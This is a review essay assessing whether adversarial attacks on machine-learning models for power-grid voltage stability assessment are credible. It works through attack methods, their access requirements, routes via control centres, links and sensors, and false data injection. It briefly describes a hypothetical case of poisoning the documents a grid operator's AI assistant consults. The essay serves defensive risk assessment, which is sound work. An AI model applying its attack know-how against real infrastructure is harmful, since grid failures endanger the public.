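# Judging whether adversarial attacks on AI in critical infrastructure are credible

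## What it means for an attack to be credible

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water supply, transport, communications and hospitals. Their operators have begun to use machine-learning models, programs that learn their rules from recorded data rather than having an engineer write them. A model may forecast demand, flag a failing transformer or judge whether a grid will recover from a short circuit. Someone can make such a model give a wrong output by altering its input in the right way, a well-documented weakness. The alteration is often small, and it can work even on a model that is almost always right on ordinary data.

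It is harder to show that this weakness threatens infrastructure than to show that it exists, because a researcher who demonstrates it usually has access to the model, the data and the input, and an attacker in the field starts with none of them. An attack's credibility is how plausible it is that a real attacker could get what the attack needs and would then choose it over the alternatives.

### Adversarial examples

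Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Their definition puts no limit on how far the input departs from a normal one. Most of the technical literature uses a narrower version, in which the attacker starts from a genuine input and may change it only slightly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, a review of attacks on grid models, give the narrower version as an optimisation problem. In simplified notation:

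maximise L(f(x + r), y) over r, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the true input, r is the change the attacker adds (the perturbation), f is the model, and y is the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The size of the perturbation is ‖r‖, often measured as the largest change to any single number in the input, and ε is the cap on that size.

A simple example shows what the attacker gains by choosing r well. When a short circuit hits a power grid, the voltage drops, and in a healthy grid it then recovers. Suppose a model takes an early and a late voltage reading at each of two points, A and B, with every reading expressed as a fraction of the normal voltage. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results and classifies the grid as stable if the total is at least 2.00. Late readings have positive weights and early ones have negative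 weights, because the model has in effect learned to detect a rise in voltage.

| Reading | Weight | True value | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | −1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| A, late | +2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| B, early | −2 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| B, late | +3 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Total | | 1.80 (unstable) | 2.20 (stable) |

The verdict has flipped, though no reading has moved by more than 0.05, because every change pushes the total in the same direction. If the attacker had raised all four readings by 0.05, the total would have reached only 1.90 and the verdict would have stayed the same. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but anyone who knows its internals can compute which direction of change in each input number increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest standard method, shifts every number by ε in that direction, and the small effects add up across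 thousands of inputs.

In image recognition, the cap ε usually represents how much change a human eye would overlook, but on a grid it has to represent something else. Zhang and colleagues point out that physical laws tie a grid's readings to one another, whereas each pixel of an image can vary on its own, so a single altered reading may look inconsistent with its neighbours. A control centre could therefore reject a perturbation that satisfies the formula.

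### Threat models

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Gilmer and colleagues complain that papers on defences often leave much of this vague, and they set out what a usable threat model must cover.

A threat model has to specify the attacker's goal, which may be one specific error or any error at all. A stability model has only two possible outputs, so the attacker can either hide a collapse or fake one. The threat model also has to specify what the attacker can do to the input. Sometimes attackers can submit whatever they like; at the other extreme, they can only make small changes to an input they are given. Attacks on grid models are mostly closer to the second case, because the grid produces the voltages. Finally, the threat model has to specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who has seen the attacker's method can train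 the model on examples of it, while one who must commit to a model first has to prepare for methods nobody has tried yet.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and learned weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker does not. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to carry out a black-box attack. The attacker can train a substitute model on the same or similar data and design the perturbation against that, send inputs to the real model and train the substitute on its outputs, or use those outputs to estimate directly which direction to change the input. Substitutes are useful because a perturbation that works on one model often works on another trained for the same task.

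White-box attacks are useful to defenders even when no outsider could mount them, because they show how badly a model can fail. But Zhang and colleagues find that most studies of attacks on grid models assume an attacker with complete information about the power system and the model's input, and that very few restrict the attacker's abilities. The headline results in this literature therefore mostly describe worst cases, and they show much more about how fragile the models are than about who could exploit them.

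### From sensor to decision

The running example here is voltage stability assessment, which means using the voltages recorded just after a fault to decide whether a grid will recover or collapse. It comes from *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid*, a 2021 study at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore by Song, Tan and colleagues.

A fault drags the voltage down, and protective equipment then disconnects the affected line. In the stable case, every bus (a junction where lines, generators or consumers connect) returns to within 10 per cent of its normal voltage. In the unstable case, voltages stay far below that or collapse. The control centre needs to know within seconds which case it faces in order to act. Engineers can simulate a grid's behaviour accurately from physical equations, but the simulation often runs more slowly than the grid changes,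 and it needs details of the fault that the control room may not have. Engineers can instead simulate thousands of faults in advance, train a model on the outcomes, and use it to classify the real voltages as they arrive.

Sensors at the buses measure those voltages, and a communication network carries the readings to the control centre. In the general scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, a step called state estimation then reconciles the noisy readings into one consistent picture of the grid, and a bad-data detector looks for readings that do not fit. The model receives the result, and an operator or an automatic system acts on the model's output. Song and colleagues use a test grid of 39 buses with 100 readings a second from each, so one second of data gives 3,900 numbers. These go to the model without state estimation, so the results do not show whether the altered voltages would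 have passed such a check.

A missed collapse can do more harm than a false alarm. If the model misses a collapse, the control centre may isolate the fault late or not at all, and the disturbance can grow into a widespread blackout. If the model raises a false alarm, the operator may disconnect customers to relieve a grid that was going to recover anyway. This harms the people who lose power, but the operator chose the disconnection and can reverse it. For either error, the attacker has to wait for a fault or cause one, because the model classifies only what follows a fault.

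This timing is one reason Song and colleagues object to assuming that every worry about image recognition applies here. They cite a demonstration in which stickers on a road made Tesla's driver-assistance system steer a car towards the opposite lane. An attacker can study the road and design the stickers well in advance. But a voltage trajectory does not exist until the fault has happened, and the model needs it about a second later. An attacker whose method depends on knowing the true input must read it from many places, compute the perturbation and deliver the altered version before the assessment runs.

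### What operators run today

An attack on a model matters only where somebody relies on the model. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) write in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict swings in supply and demand. Their source for this is a web page from Plexigrid, a grid software company, which is better evidence of how operators use AI than of how widely they use it.

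*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of the electric load in Texas, is more specific. It lists two machine-learning tools under current uses, neither of which assesses stability. One forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, while the other detects anomalies in market prices. PJM (2024), which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, described its work as exploration and experiment and did not expect AI to reach its potential quickly.

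Control rooms have established tools for reliability. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, North American Electric Reliability Corporation standards require the responsible operators to carry out a real-time assessment every 30 minutes. They use tools such as contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if a given line or generator failed. Judging a fault within a second or so of its occurrence is a different task.

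Learned models have come closest to use in the control room in dynamic security assessment, the wider task of checking whether a grid would withstand a range of disturbances. Zhang and colleagues mention the iTesla project, which developed a decision-tree toolbox for the European transmission system, and a similar method that its developers validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans. But decision trees are much simpler than neural networks, and developing a toolbox or validating a method falls short of routine use. Voltage stability assessment with neural networks is still a proposal in the literature. In *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems*, Li, Zhang and Li (2025) offer a framework for making it robust to cyberattacks. One of the three works at a county branch of a State Grid company in China, which suggests that utilities are at least interested.

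On the public evidence, learned voltage stability assessment is still at the research stage. Stewart and colleagues note that utilities often buy products with AI already inside them, and that no widespread regulation governs its use in the sector, so an operator may be using such a model without having disclosed it. For now, the Nanyang study is more useful to people deciding whether and how to build such a system than to people defending one.

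Infrastructure operators have also begun using generative AI. Stewart and colleagues describe VoltWrite, a private language-model system that Dairyland Power Cooperative launched in 2025 and offers to other rural cooperatives; field inspectors can use it through augmented-reality glasses. *SoK*, a 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues from Australia's national science agency, reports growing use of general-purpose AI across energy, water, transport and health care. It sketches a hypothetical case in which an attacker tampers with the documents that a grid operator's AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The case shows that an infrastructure model's data can come from a manual or a vendor's notice as well as from a sensor. Attacking through documents is a quite different problem, because documents, unlike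 sensor readings, do not change a hundred times a second.

### Effectiveness, feasibility, credibility and risk

People who argue about these attacks tend to conflate four things, and one example is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a control centre runs a learned stability model, and an intruder inside the centre's office network can alter the readings from every bus before the model receives them.

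Effectiveness is how much the attack degrades the model's output, assuming the attacker has everything the attack requires. It is very high here, because one method in the Nanyang experiments cut the model's accuracy from 99.5 to 15.5 per cent when it could alter all 39 voltage traces. Feasibility is whether an attacker can meet those requirements. It is also high for this intruder, because all the readings pass through a place the intruder already controls.

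The attack nonetheless has low credibility. Song and colleagues call such an attacker "ill-motivated", because someone in that position could change the model's output directly and would not need to fool the model. An attack can be possible and devastating but still lack credibility because nobody has a reason to carry it out.

Risk combines the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. The risk from this particular attack is small as long as hardly anyone would choose it, and zero at a control centre that has no such model. But a finding that an adversarial attack is not credible does not mean that an intruder able to mount it poses little risk.

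Song and colleagues use a procedure to judge credibility, which they restate in a longer 2024 journal version, *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*. They determine the minimum that each attack requires, ask how feasible those requirements are on a real grid, and then test defences. They weigh the requirements unequally, because reading and altering measurements as they arrive is often harder than obtaining static information, such as the model's internals or its training data. The procedure is sensible, but as written its middle step covers only what an attacker could do. Motive needs its own step, because Song and colleagues dismiss the insider on motive alone.

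To judge whether an attack is credible, an assessor first has to establish which measurements the attacker must read or alter, how many, how quickly, and with what knowledge of the model. The assessor also has to identify how the altered data would reach the model, since "the attacker modifies the input" can mean anything from holding an antenna near a sensor to breaking the encryption on a network link. The assessment should then cover who has the skill and money to use that route, and what such a person or state would want from a wrong output. Finally, it should include a reason why the attacker would not get the same result directly, for instance by opening the circuit breakers. Gilmer and colleagues treat an easier route of that kind as a sign that research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about the system's security.

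## What an attack requires: access and knowledge

Song and colleagues worked out the minimum requirements of six well-known attack methods by running each against the same stability model on the same simulated grid. In the journal version, they present the procedure as an algorithm that others could apply to other models.

For each attack, the assessor generates adversarial examples and then checks which of a set of possible requirements must be met for the attack to mislead the model. The assessor lists those requirements and uses the list to judge whether the attack is credible before testing defences.

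A computer can do most of this, but the algorithm has no rule for turning a list of requirements into a verdict on credibility, so that step takes judgement. Checking requirements one at a time also gives wrong results when one can substitute for another. Two of the six attacks need either the model's internals or its training data. Because they still work when only one of these is missing, someone applying the algorithm literally would record that they need neither. Song and colleagues avoid this error by writing "either" in their results, but someone applying the algorithm elsewhere could easily miss the problem.

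### The grid and the model

The experiments use the New England test system, a standard research model of a transmission grid with 10 generators and 39 buses. Song and colleagues simulated it in PSS/E, a commercial program for modeling power grids. Each run began with a short circuit on all three phases at a random bus. After 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, one or two transmission lines disconnected to clear the fault, which also changed the grid's layout. The simulated electricity demand included many induction motors, which Song and colleagues describe as the driving force behind short-term voltage problems. A motor that slows during a voltage dip draws more current, which keeps the voltage down.

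These runs produced 6,536 voltage trajectories: 4,536 for training the model, 1,000 for validating it and 1,000 for testing the attacks. Each input is a row of 3,900 readings from the first second after the fault clears, arranged bus by bus.

The model is a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along its input to detect local patterns. Each filter in the first layer spans five readings, or about a twentieth of a second. Four layers of filters feed two layers of 512 units each, and a final layer outputs the classification. The model was right on 99.5 per cent of the validation set, and its errors were all missed collapses rather than false alarms.

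### The four requirements

Read access is the ability to see the true measurements as they arrive. The attacks in this study require reading the voltages at all 39 buses for the whole second. Write access is the ability to change the measurements before the model receives them. The number of buses matters most for write access, because each additional bus takes the attacker more effort.

The other two requirements, knowledge of the model's internals and access to its training data, are static, so an attacker can meet them months in advance. The training data here is voltage trajectories labelled with the correct answers. Song and colleagues give both requirements very little weight because they have in mind an intruder who stays inside an operator's systems for a long time and can, for example, trick employees into handing over files. Even a copy of the program that runs the model would be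 enough to train a substitute.

### Six ways to compute a perturbation

Four of the methods are input-specific, so the attacker must see each input before computing a perturbation for it. The other two are universal, so the attacker can prepare a perturbation in advance and use it to mislead the model on many inputs.

In the notation used earlier, the perturbation in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

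r = ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

Here ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each reading increases, and the attacker uses only its sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and brings any change that exceeds the cap back within it.

With DeepFool, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the input that will change its classification. The boundary between "stable" and "unstable" is usually curved, but the attacker treats it as flat near the current input, moves the input towards it, and repeats the calculation from there.

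The Carlini–Wagner method also aims for a small change, but it combines size and success in one quantity that the attacker minimises. For a model with two possible answers, this is

‖r‖ + c · max(z(correct) − z(wrong), −κ)

Here z(correct) and z(wrong) are the scores that the model gives the two answers, and c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making it succeed. κ sets the margin by which the wrong answer must outscore the correct one. Song and colleagues used κ = 0, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the scores further once they are equal.

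To make a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), the attacker runs DeepFool on many recorded inputs and accumulates the results into one fixed row of changes. A universal adversarial network (UAN) is a second neural network that the attacker trains to turn random numbers into perturbations. Each draw gives a different perturbation, but none depends on the true voltages. Song and colleagues built both from 1,000 of the model's training trajectories and tried them on the 1,000 test trajectories.

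### Limiting what the attacker can change

To find out how many buses each attack needs, Song and colleagues used a mask, a row of 3,900 ones and zeros with ones only at the readings from buses the attacker controls. Multiplying a perturbation by the mask removes every change at the other buses. They applied the mask once for FGSM, which has only one step, and at every step for the iterative methods. Masking at every step lets the search find the most effective changes at the controlled buses. They increased the number of controlled buses from 1 to 39, mostly in steps of five.

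Song and colleagues also had to make the attacks comparable in size, because almost any method will work if it can change the voltages enough. They used DeepFool as a guide because it finds the smallest change that works. When the attacker controlled 25 buses or fewer, DeepFool's average perturbation per bus was between 0.27 and 2.12 per unit, where 1 per unit is the normal voltage. They considered this unreasonably large and used DeepFool only with 30 buses or more, where the average was at most 0.16. They also tried PGD with caps of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 per unit and found that the two larger caps worked if the attacker controlled enough buses. They chose a cap of 0.2 for FGSM, PGD and the two universal attacks. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations averaged 0.18.

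These figures may not measure the same thing. The cap of 0.2 applies to each reading separately, whereas DeepFool's figure is a Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If that sum runs over a bus's 100 readings, moving every reading by 0.2 gives a norm of 2.0. The DeepFool perturbations that Song and colleagues rejected would then be about the same size as the FGSM perturbations they accepted, or smaller. Neither version of the study defines the norm precisely enough to settle this. The decision to leave out DeepFool on fewer than 30 buses is therefore poor evidence that DeepFool needs that many.

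### What the attacks achieved

Random noise hardly affects the model. Song and colleagues added random noise, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2, to every reading, and the model still classified 99.3 per cent of the test trajectories correctly. They drew the noise from a much wider distribution before clipping it, so most of the changes were at the full 0.2. FGSM with the same cap on all 39 buses reduced accuracy to 45.4 per cent. The two perturbations were similar in size, so the damage came from the choice of which readings to raise and which to lower.

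The next table gives the model's accuracy at the points where it changes most. In the last column, the attacker does not know the model's weights and computes the perturbation on a substitute model.

| Attack | Accuracy, attacker knows the model | Accuracy, attacker uses a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.2% with 15 buses, 45.5% with 20 | 95.7% with 15 buses, 56.7% with 20 |
| PGD | 95.4% with 15 buses, 57.6% with 20 | 63.3% with 30 buses, 46.1% with 35 |
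| DeepFool | 15.2% with 30 buses, 8.0% with 35 | 84.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 15.5% with 39 buses, little effect with fewer | 99.6% |
| UAP | 99.2% with 20 buses, 50.0% with 25 | Similar |
| UAN | 99.2% with 15 buses, 62.8% with 20 | Similar |

Carlini–Wagner does almost nothing here until the attacker controls every bus, although image-recognition researchers often regard it as the strongest of these methods. DeepFool does the most damage, but only for an attacker who has the model's internals and can read and alter most of the grid's voltages. FGSM, the crudest method, transfers from the substitute to the real model better than the other input-specific methods. Song and colleagues attribute this to the more refined methods fitting the substitute too closely. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a study of attacks on streaming data, likewise found that simple attacks such as FGSM can transfer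 better than PGD when the attacker carefully chooses which inputs to attack.

From these results Song and colleagues derived the minimum that each attack requires:

| Attack | Read access | Write access | Model internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | Some buses | Either internals or data | Either internals or data |
| PGD | Yes | Some buses | Either internals or data | Either internals or data |
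| DeepFool | Yes | Some buses | Yes | No |
| Carlini–Wagner | Yes | All buses | Yes | No |
| UAP | No | Some buses | No | Yes |
| UAN | No | Some buses | No | Yes |

Their verdict depends most on the read-access column. They conclude that the two universal attacks are credible, to about the same degree as false data injection, which grid researchers have long studied. They consider the four input-specific attacks less credible.

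### Where "half the buses" comes from

When the attacker controls 15 buses, no attack brings accuracy below 84 per cent. With 20 buses, FGSM, PGD and UAN greatly reduce accuracy, and UAP has a similar effect at 25. Controlling further buses takes more resources and, for the universal attacks, adds little. Song and colleagues conclude that an attacker should aim to control about half the buses (20 out of 39 is 51 per cent).

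This is a reasonable rule of thumb for where returns diminish, but the experiments do not establish the stronger claim that ends both versions of the study, that an effective attack needs at least half the buses. The study tested nothing between 15 and 20 buses, so the sharp drop could come at 16, which is 41 per cent. The claim also depends on what counts as effective. Song and colleagues, when discussing defences, call an attack effective if it lowers accuracy to 80 per cent or less. FGSM on 15 buses does not lower it that far, but it makes the model wrong about one time in six, and few operators would keep relying on such a model during a fault.

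The study also tried only one set of buses of each size, always giving the attacker the buses with the lowest numbers. An attacker with 20 buses therefore controls buses 1 to 20 and none of the generator buses, which are buses 30 to 39 in the study's diagram of the grid. Yet instability is easiest to observe at the generators and at the buses that supply large motors. Because the buses are always added in the same order, the Carlini–Wagner result could mean that the method needs every bus, as Song and colleagues say, or that it needs one of the last four.

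They did not try other sets because there are 635,745,396 ways to choose 10 buses out of 39, too many to test. An attacker with a substitute model would not need to try them all. The attacker could find the single most useful bus, then the best one to add to it, and so on. Ranking all 39 buses this way takes at most 780 trials. The resulting set might not be the best possible, but it would probably be better than taking buses in numerical order. The true minimum could be well below 20 buses. In the field, however, attackers have to take the buses they can reach, and those may be less useful than the first 20.

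There is also no evidence that the proportion holds on other grids. The rule comes from one small test grid and one type of neural network. A real transmission system can have thousands of buses, and attacking half of them would be much harder than attacking 20. A different neural network might also depend heavily on a few buses or spread its reliance more evenly.

### How large the changes are

The rule also depends on letting the attacker change each voltage by up to 0.2 per unit, twice the 10 per cent deviation that the study itself treats as acceptable in a recovered grid. *QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which studies the same task on the same test grid, treats voltages that stay above 0.9 per unit as clearly stable and persistent drops below 0.7 as clearly unstable. An attacker allowed a change of 0.2 could therefore lift a voltage from the edge of clear instability to the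 edge of clear stability.

At that point the attack may not exploit any flaw in the model. If the altered readings look like those of a healthy grid, even a perfect model would classify the grid as stable. The comparison with random noise does not address this, because noise raises some readings and lowers others. The study does not test better comparisons, such as a constant increase at every bus or a recording of an earlier recovery played back in place of the true readings. If either worked as well as FGSM, an attacker with write access would not need adversarial machine learning.

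Smaller changes can also do harm. In *QSTAformer*, Li and colleagues limit the changes to between 0.01 and 0.05 per unit, which they say is within normal sensor error. They report that the accuracy of their undefended model, a transformer with a simulated quantum circuit added, fell sharply as the changes grew. They do not vary the number of buses, so their result cannot show whether half the buses would still be enough with changes this small. In DeepFool's figures, the change needed grows as the number of buses falls, so an attacker who had to stay within sensor error would probably need more buses than the rule suggests.

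The shape of the perturbation also matters. Song and colleagues note that an attacker could constrain the altered voltages to stay smooth over time, but they do not impose this constraint. An FGSM perturbation can therefore add 0.2 to one reading and subtract 0.2 from the next, a hundredth of a second later, and a simple check for sudden jumps might catch it. The physical laws that tie a grid's readings together also constrain the attacker. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), these laws make methods taken straight from image recognition ineffective against models that detect false data. Either constraint would make an attack harder than it was in the Nanyang experiments.

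### What 50 per cent accuracy means

The universal attacks reduce accuracy to about 50 per cent, but a model can score 50 per cent without guessing at random. On a test set of, say, 500 stable and 500 unstable trajectories, a model that called every trajectory stable would score 50 per cent and miss all 500 collapses. It would get the same score by calling every trajectory unstable, but would then miss no collapses and raise 500 false alarms. Random guessing would produce about 250 errors of each kind.

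A universal attack may produce only one kind of error. In the worked example with four voltage readings, the perturbation would raise the model's total by 0.40 for any input, so it could turn "unstable" into "stable" but never the reverse. A neural network is not a weighted sum and need not behave this way, but if it does even roughly, an accuracy of 50 per cent could mean that the attack succeeded completely against one of the two classes. Song and colleagues treat the universal attack as a more modest threat than DeepFool, which achieves a near-total reversal, but the two could be equally useful to an attacker who only wants to hide collapses.

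This cannot be settled from their figures, which give accuracy under attack without dividing the errors into missed collapses and false alarms. Neither version gives the number of stable and unstable trajectories in its main text. The error rates on normal data do not help either. With no false alarms, an accuracy of 99.5 per cent on 1,000 validation trajectories means about five missed collapses. The reported false negative rate is also 0.5 per cent. If that is a share of the unstable cases, nearly all the trajectories were unstable. More probably it is a share of all trajectories, in which case it does not show what proportion were unstable.

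An assessor cannot safely assume that a data set is evenly split between stable and unstable cases. In *QSTAformer*, Li and colleagues simulated 2,040 cases on the same grid and at first could label only 192 as stable and 698 as unstable. They used a clustering method to label the 1,150 ambiguous cases, then generated artificial trajectories until they had 10,000, split almost evenly between stable and unstable. The balance of such a data set, and any accuracy figure calculated from it, depend on the choices of the people who made it. In their separate work on resilience to cyberattacks, Li and colleagues report other scores besides accuracy, including the F1 score, but that also combines missed collapses and false alarms into one number, and an assessor needs them separately.

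### How much a black-box attacker knows

According to the requirements table, four of the six attacks work without the model's internals, and Song and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is a weak defence. But the attacker in their black-box tests still knows a lot about the model. The attacker's substitute model has the same structure, settings and training data as the real one, and differs only in its random starting weights. The tests show convincingly that hiding the weights alone achieves little, but not what an outsider without this knowledge could do.

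An outsider would have to guess the network's structure and produce labelled trajectories without the operator's data. This is easy for the New England system, since researchers have published the details. For a real grid, the attacker would need a simulation with roughly the right lines, generators, loads and protection settings. A perturbation from a substitute model trained on such a simulation might work on the real model, but Song and colleagues did not test this. Their argument that a patient intruder could steal the training data is plausible, but that intruder would already have broken into the operator's systems.

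Some entries in the table may also reflect the settings rather than the methods. Carlini–Wagner left accuracy at 99.6 per cent when the attacker used a substitute model, so the table lists knowledge of the real model's internals as a requirement. But with κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the substitute's classification is about to change, and it will not fool a real model whose boundary lies slightly further away. Li, Ma and colleagues set the equivalent parameter to 2, and the same method reduced accuracy to about 20 per cent in their grey-box tests, where the attacker has limited knowledge of the model. Their model and data are different, so this does not refute the entry, but an assessor should not assume that keeping the internals secret would stop the attack.

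The labels "black-box" and "white-box" mean different things in different studies. Li, Ma and colleagues leave out black-box attacks because, as they describe them, such attacks rely on sending the model many queries, which an operator would notice. The Nanyang attacker sends none to the live model. In the work on resilience to cyberattacks, Li and colleagues combined FGSM with a denial-of-service attack and tested five models they had trained to withstand both. All five did worse against the black-box version than the white-box one; the best model scored 94.13 per cent under the black-box attack and 96.66 per cent under the white-box attack. If the labels ranked attackers by strength, we would expect the opposite, though Li and colleagues say they did not design the tests for such a comparison. It is safer to ask what access and knowledge the attacker had in each experiment.

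### Timing

Song and colleagues rate the input-specific attacks as less credible mainly because the attacker needs the whole trajectory before computing anything. The computation is quick, since they report that their model takes about a millisecond to classify an input on a graphics processor, and FGSM needs only one gradient. Holding the data back is harder, because the attacker has to keep the first reading for a full second to alter it based on the last. Li, Ma and colleagues give the typical communication delay for such measurements as 0.02 to 0.05 seconds, so a control centre that checks when its data arrive should notice readings that are a second late. The attacker could avoid this delay only by altering the data after the control centre has collected the full second of readings.

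This protection depends on the length of the window. Li, Ma and colleagues found that their model worked best with 0.09 seconds of data. An attacker facing that model would have to hold the readings back for less than a tenth of a second, which is much easier to pass off as ordinary delay. The faster assessment that operators want could make one of the harder requirements easier to meet, although the attacker would also have less time.

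Some attacks that use live data need only part of it. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a method for streaming input in which the attacker sees only past readings and changes only future ones. The attacker uses the readings so far to estimate which changes will work best on the rest. Watching longer improves the estimate but leaves fewer readings to alter. *INTARG* (2026) applies a similar idea to forecasting models. Its attacker knows the model, stores a limited amount of recent data, and alters only a fraction of the time steps, choosing those where the model is most confident.

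Such an attacker might target a stability model by watching the first 0.3 seconds after a fault and altering the remaining 0.7, without delaying anything. The requirements table has no row for this. Its "yes" under read access is correct for the four input-specific methods that Song and colleagues tested, but other attacks using live data may not need the full trajectory. Neither of these works tests whether a partial view would be enough to fool a stability model, so that question remains open.

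The universal attacks have a timing requirement, which the table also leaves out. A universal perturbation is a row of 3,900 changes, each meant for a particular bus at a particular moment after the fault clears. In the experiments, every change lands in its intended position, but a real attacker does not know when the next fault will come. If the perturbation starts a tenth of a second late, every change falls ten readings away from that position, and a pattern that raises one reading and lowers the next may lose much of its effect. Running it continuously would not help, because it would start at a random point relative to the fault and would distort the readings in normal operation, when operators have time to investigate.

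Attackers of video classifiers face the same problem. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019), a survey, describes an attack on real-time video in which the perturbation had to allow for uncertainty about where each clip begins. An attacker on a grid might likewise design a perturbation that works from any starting point, but this could make it weaker or require more buses. Otherwise, the universal attacker needs some sign that a fault has just cleared, though not the full set of voltages. A fault usually lowers the voltage over a wide area, so a single sensor might provide this trigger, but equipment at 20 separate buses would then have to start within a few hundredths of a second of each other.

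## How altered data could reach the model

In the Nanyang experiments, a program alters the voltages by adding one row of 3,900 numbers to another in a computer's memory. On a real grid, the attacker has to do this somewhere between the equipment that measures the voltage and the model that classifies it. The implementation route is where and how the attacker makes the change.

An attacker may be able to meet a requirement such as "write access to 20 buses" by several routes, some much harder than others. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (Zografopoulos, Ospina and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes an attacker by knowledge, resources and access, and treats the target and the technique separately. The route also imposes constraints that the formula for an adversarial example leaves out. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024), a survey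 of 34 studies, lists the main ones: the attacker can make only some kinds of change, the changes have to survive any processing that comes before the model, and the result has to look plausible.

### Control centre, links and sensors

Song and colleagues consider three routes to the stability model: the control centre's own network, the communication links from the buses, and the sensors.

An intruder in the control centre's enterprise network could alter the readings from every bus after they arrive. All the data come together there, so one point of entry may be enough. Input-specific attacks are also easiest there, because the full second of readings has already arrived and the attacker does not have to delay anything. Song and colleagues assume that a position in the enterprise network gives access to the measurements, though they dismiss this intruder as ill-motivated. Where an operator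 keeps its office computers separate from its control systems, the intruder must also cross that boundary.

An attacker on the communication links must intercept the true readings, for example at a router, so that the control centre receives only the altered version. The attacker must also defeat the cryptographic protection on the data. Someone with the master keys can do this, but an attacker who has obtained them is already strong. The alternative is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Song and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library. They add that such flaws turn up unpredictably and are often expensive to obtain.

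This may overstate the difficulty on some grids. Zografopoulos and colleagues write that manufacturers often design field devices without security in mind. They also cite security reports that professionals already knew of 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in 2020, though that figure probably describes computing in general rather than power grids. In March 2019, attackers used a known flaw in a firewall's web interface to cut communication between a US utility's generators and its energy management system. The incident shows only that attackers can cut a link, which is much easier than altering the data it carries without anyone noticing.

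The number of break-ins an attacker needs depends on how the readings travel, not just on the number of buses. If the readings from 20 buses pass through one router, an attacker who controls that router and has the necessary keys might not need to break in anywhere else. If every substation has its own protected connection, the attacker might need 20 break-ins. The New England test system represents generators, lines and loads but no data network, so the experiments cannot show which case is more realistic.

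To alter data at the sensors, the attacker would direct electromagnetic interference at the measuring equipment from a distance. A voltage sensor produces an analogue signal that other equipment converts into numbers, so interference in the signal also changes the numbers. Encryption does not help, because the reading is already false when the equipment encrypts it. The attacker does not need access to any network. Song and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that such interference is feasible, but they call the attack delicate and say it requires extensive skill.

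The experiments did not test whether interference could produce the perturbations. A universal perturbation requires a hundred separate changes at each bus within one second, each of up to a fifth of the normal voltage. The attacker would have to impose this pattern at about 20 places, probably from outside the substation fence, on equipment that already works in strong electrical noise. A smoother pattern would be easier to transmit, but the experiments do not show whether it would still mislead the model.

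### Why input-specific attacks rule out the sensors

The attackers in the Nanyang study need the whole trajectory, including its last reading, to compute an input-specific perturbation. By the time of that last reading, the sensors have already taken the other 99 readings at each bus and sent them on. Interference can change only the voltage that a sensor is measuring at that moment, so the attackers compute the perturbation too late to add it to the readings this way.

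Song and colleagues conclude that an input-specific attacker has to work on the links instead. The attacker must compromise the links from all 39 buses, even to alter only 20, because the computation uses every voltage. The attacker must also collect the readings in one place and send the altered values back out to the right links before the control centre notices that they are missing. Methods that need only some of the voltages would relax this requirement, but someone at the sensors would still need a way to read the voltages at distant buses as they arrive.

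A universal perturbation is ready before the fault happens, so the attacker can transmit it without knowing the voltages. At a sensor, the interference adds to whatever the equipment would otherwise have measured. On a link, the attacker has to decrypt each reading, add the prepared number and encrypt the result, and therefore sees the true values one bus at a time. The "no" under read access in the requirements table is therefore strictly true only at the sensors. On the links, it means that the attacker does not have to gather readings from different buses or wait for the end of the second, which still makes the attack much simpler.

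### How false data injection passes the bad-data check

Song and colleagues argue for taking universal perturbations seriously by comparing them with false data injection against state estimation. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes the classic version of that attack, which involves no learned model.

In their version, the control centre reconciles its noisy readings using a simplified, linear description of power flow:

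z = Hs + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, s is the state of the grid (the voltage angles at its buses) and e is the measurement error. H is a matrix, a table of numbers that follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid has more meters than unknowns, so the control centre looks for the state that best fits all the readings:

ŝ = Kz, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

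W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The derivation relies only on KH being the identity matrix, which means that if the readings fit some state perfectly, the estimate is that state.

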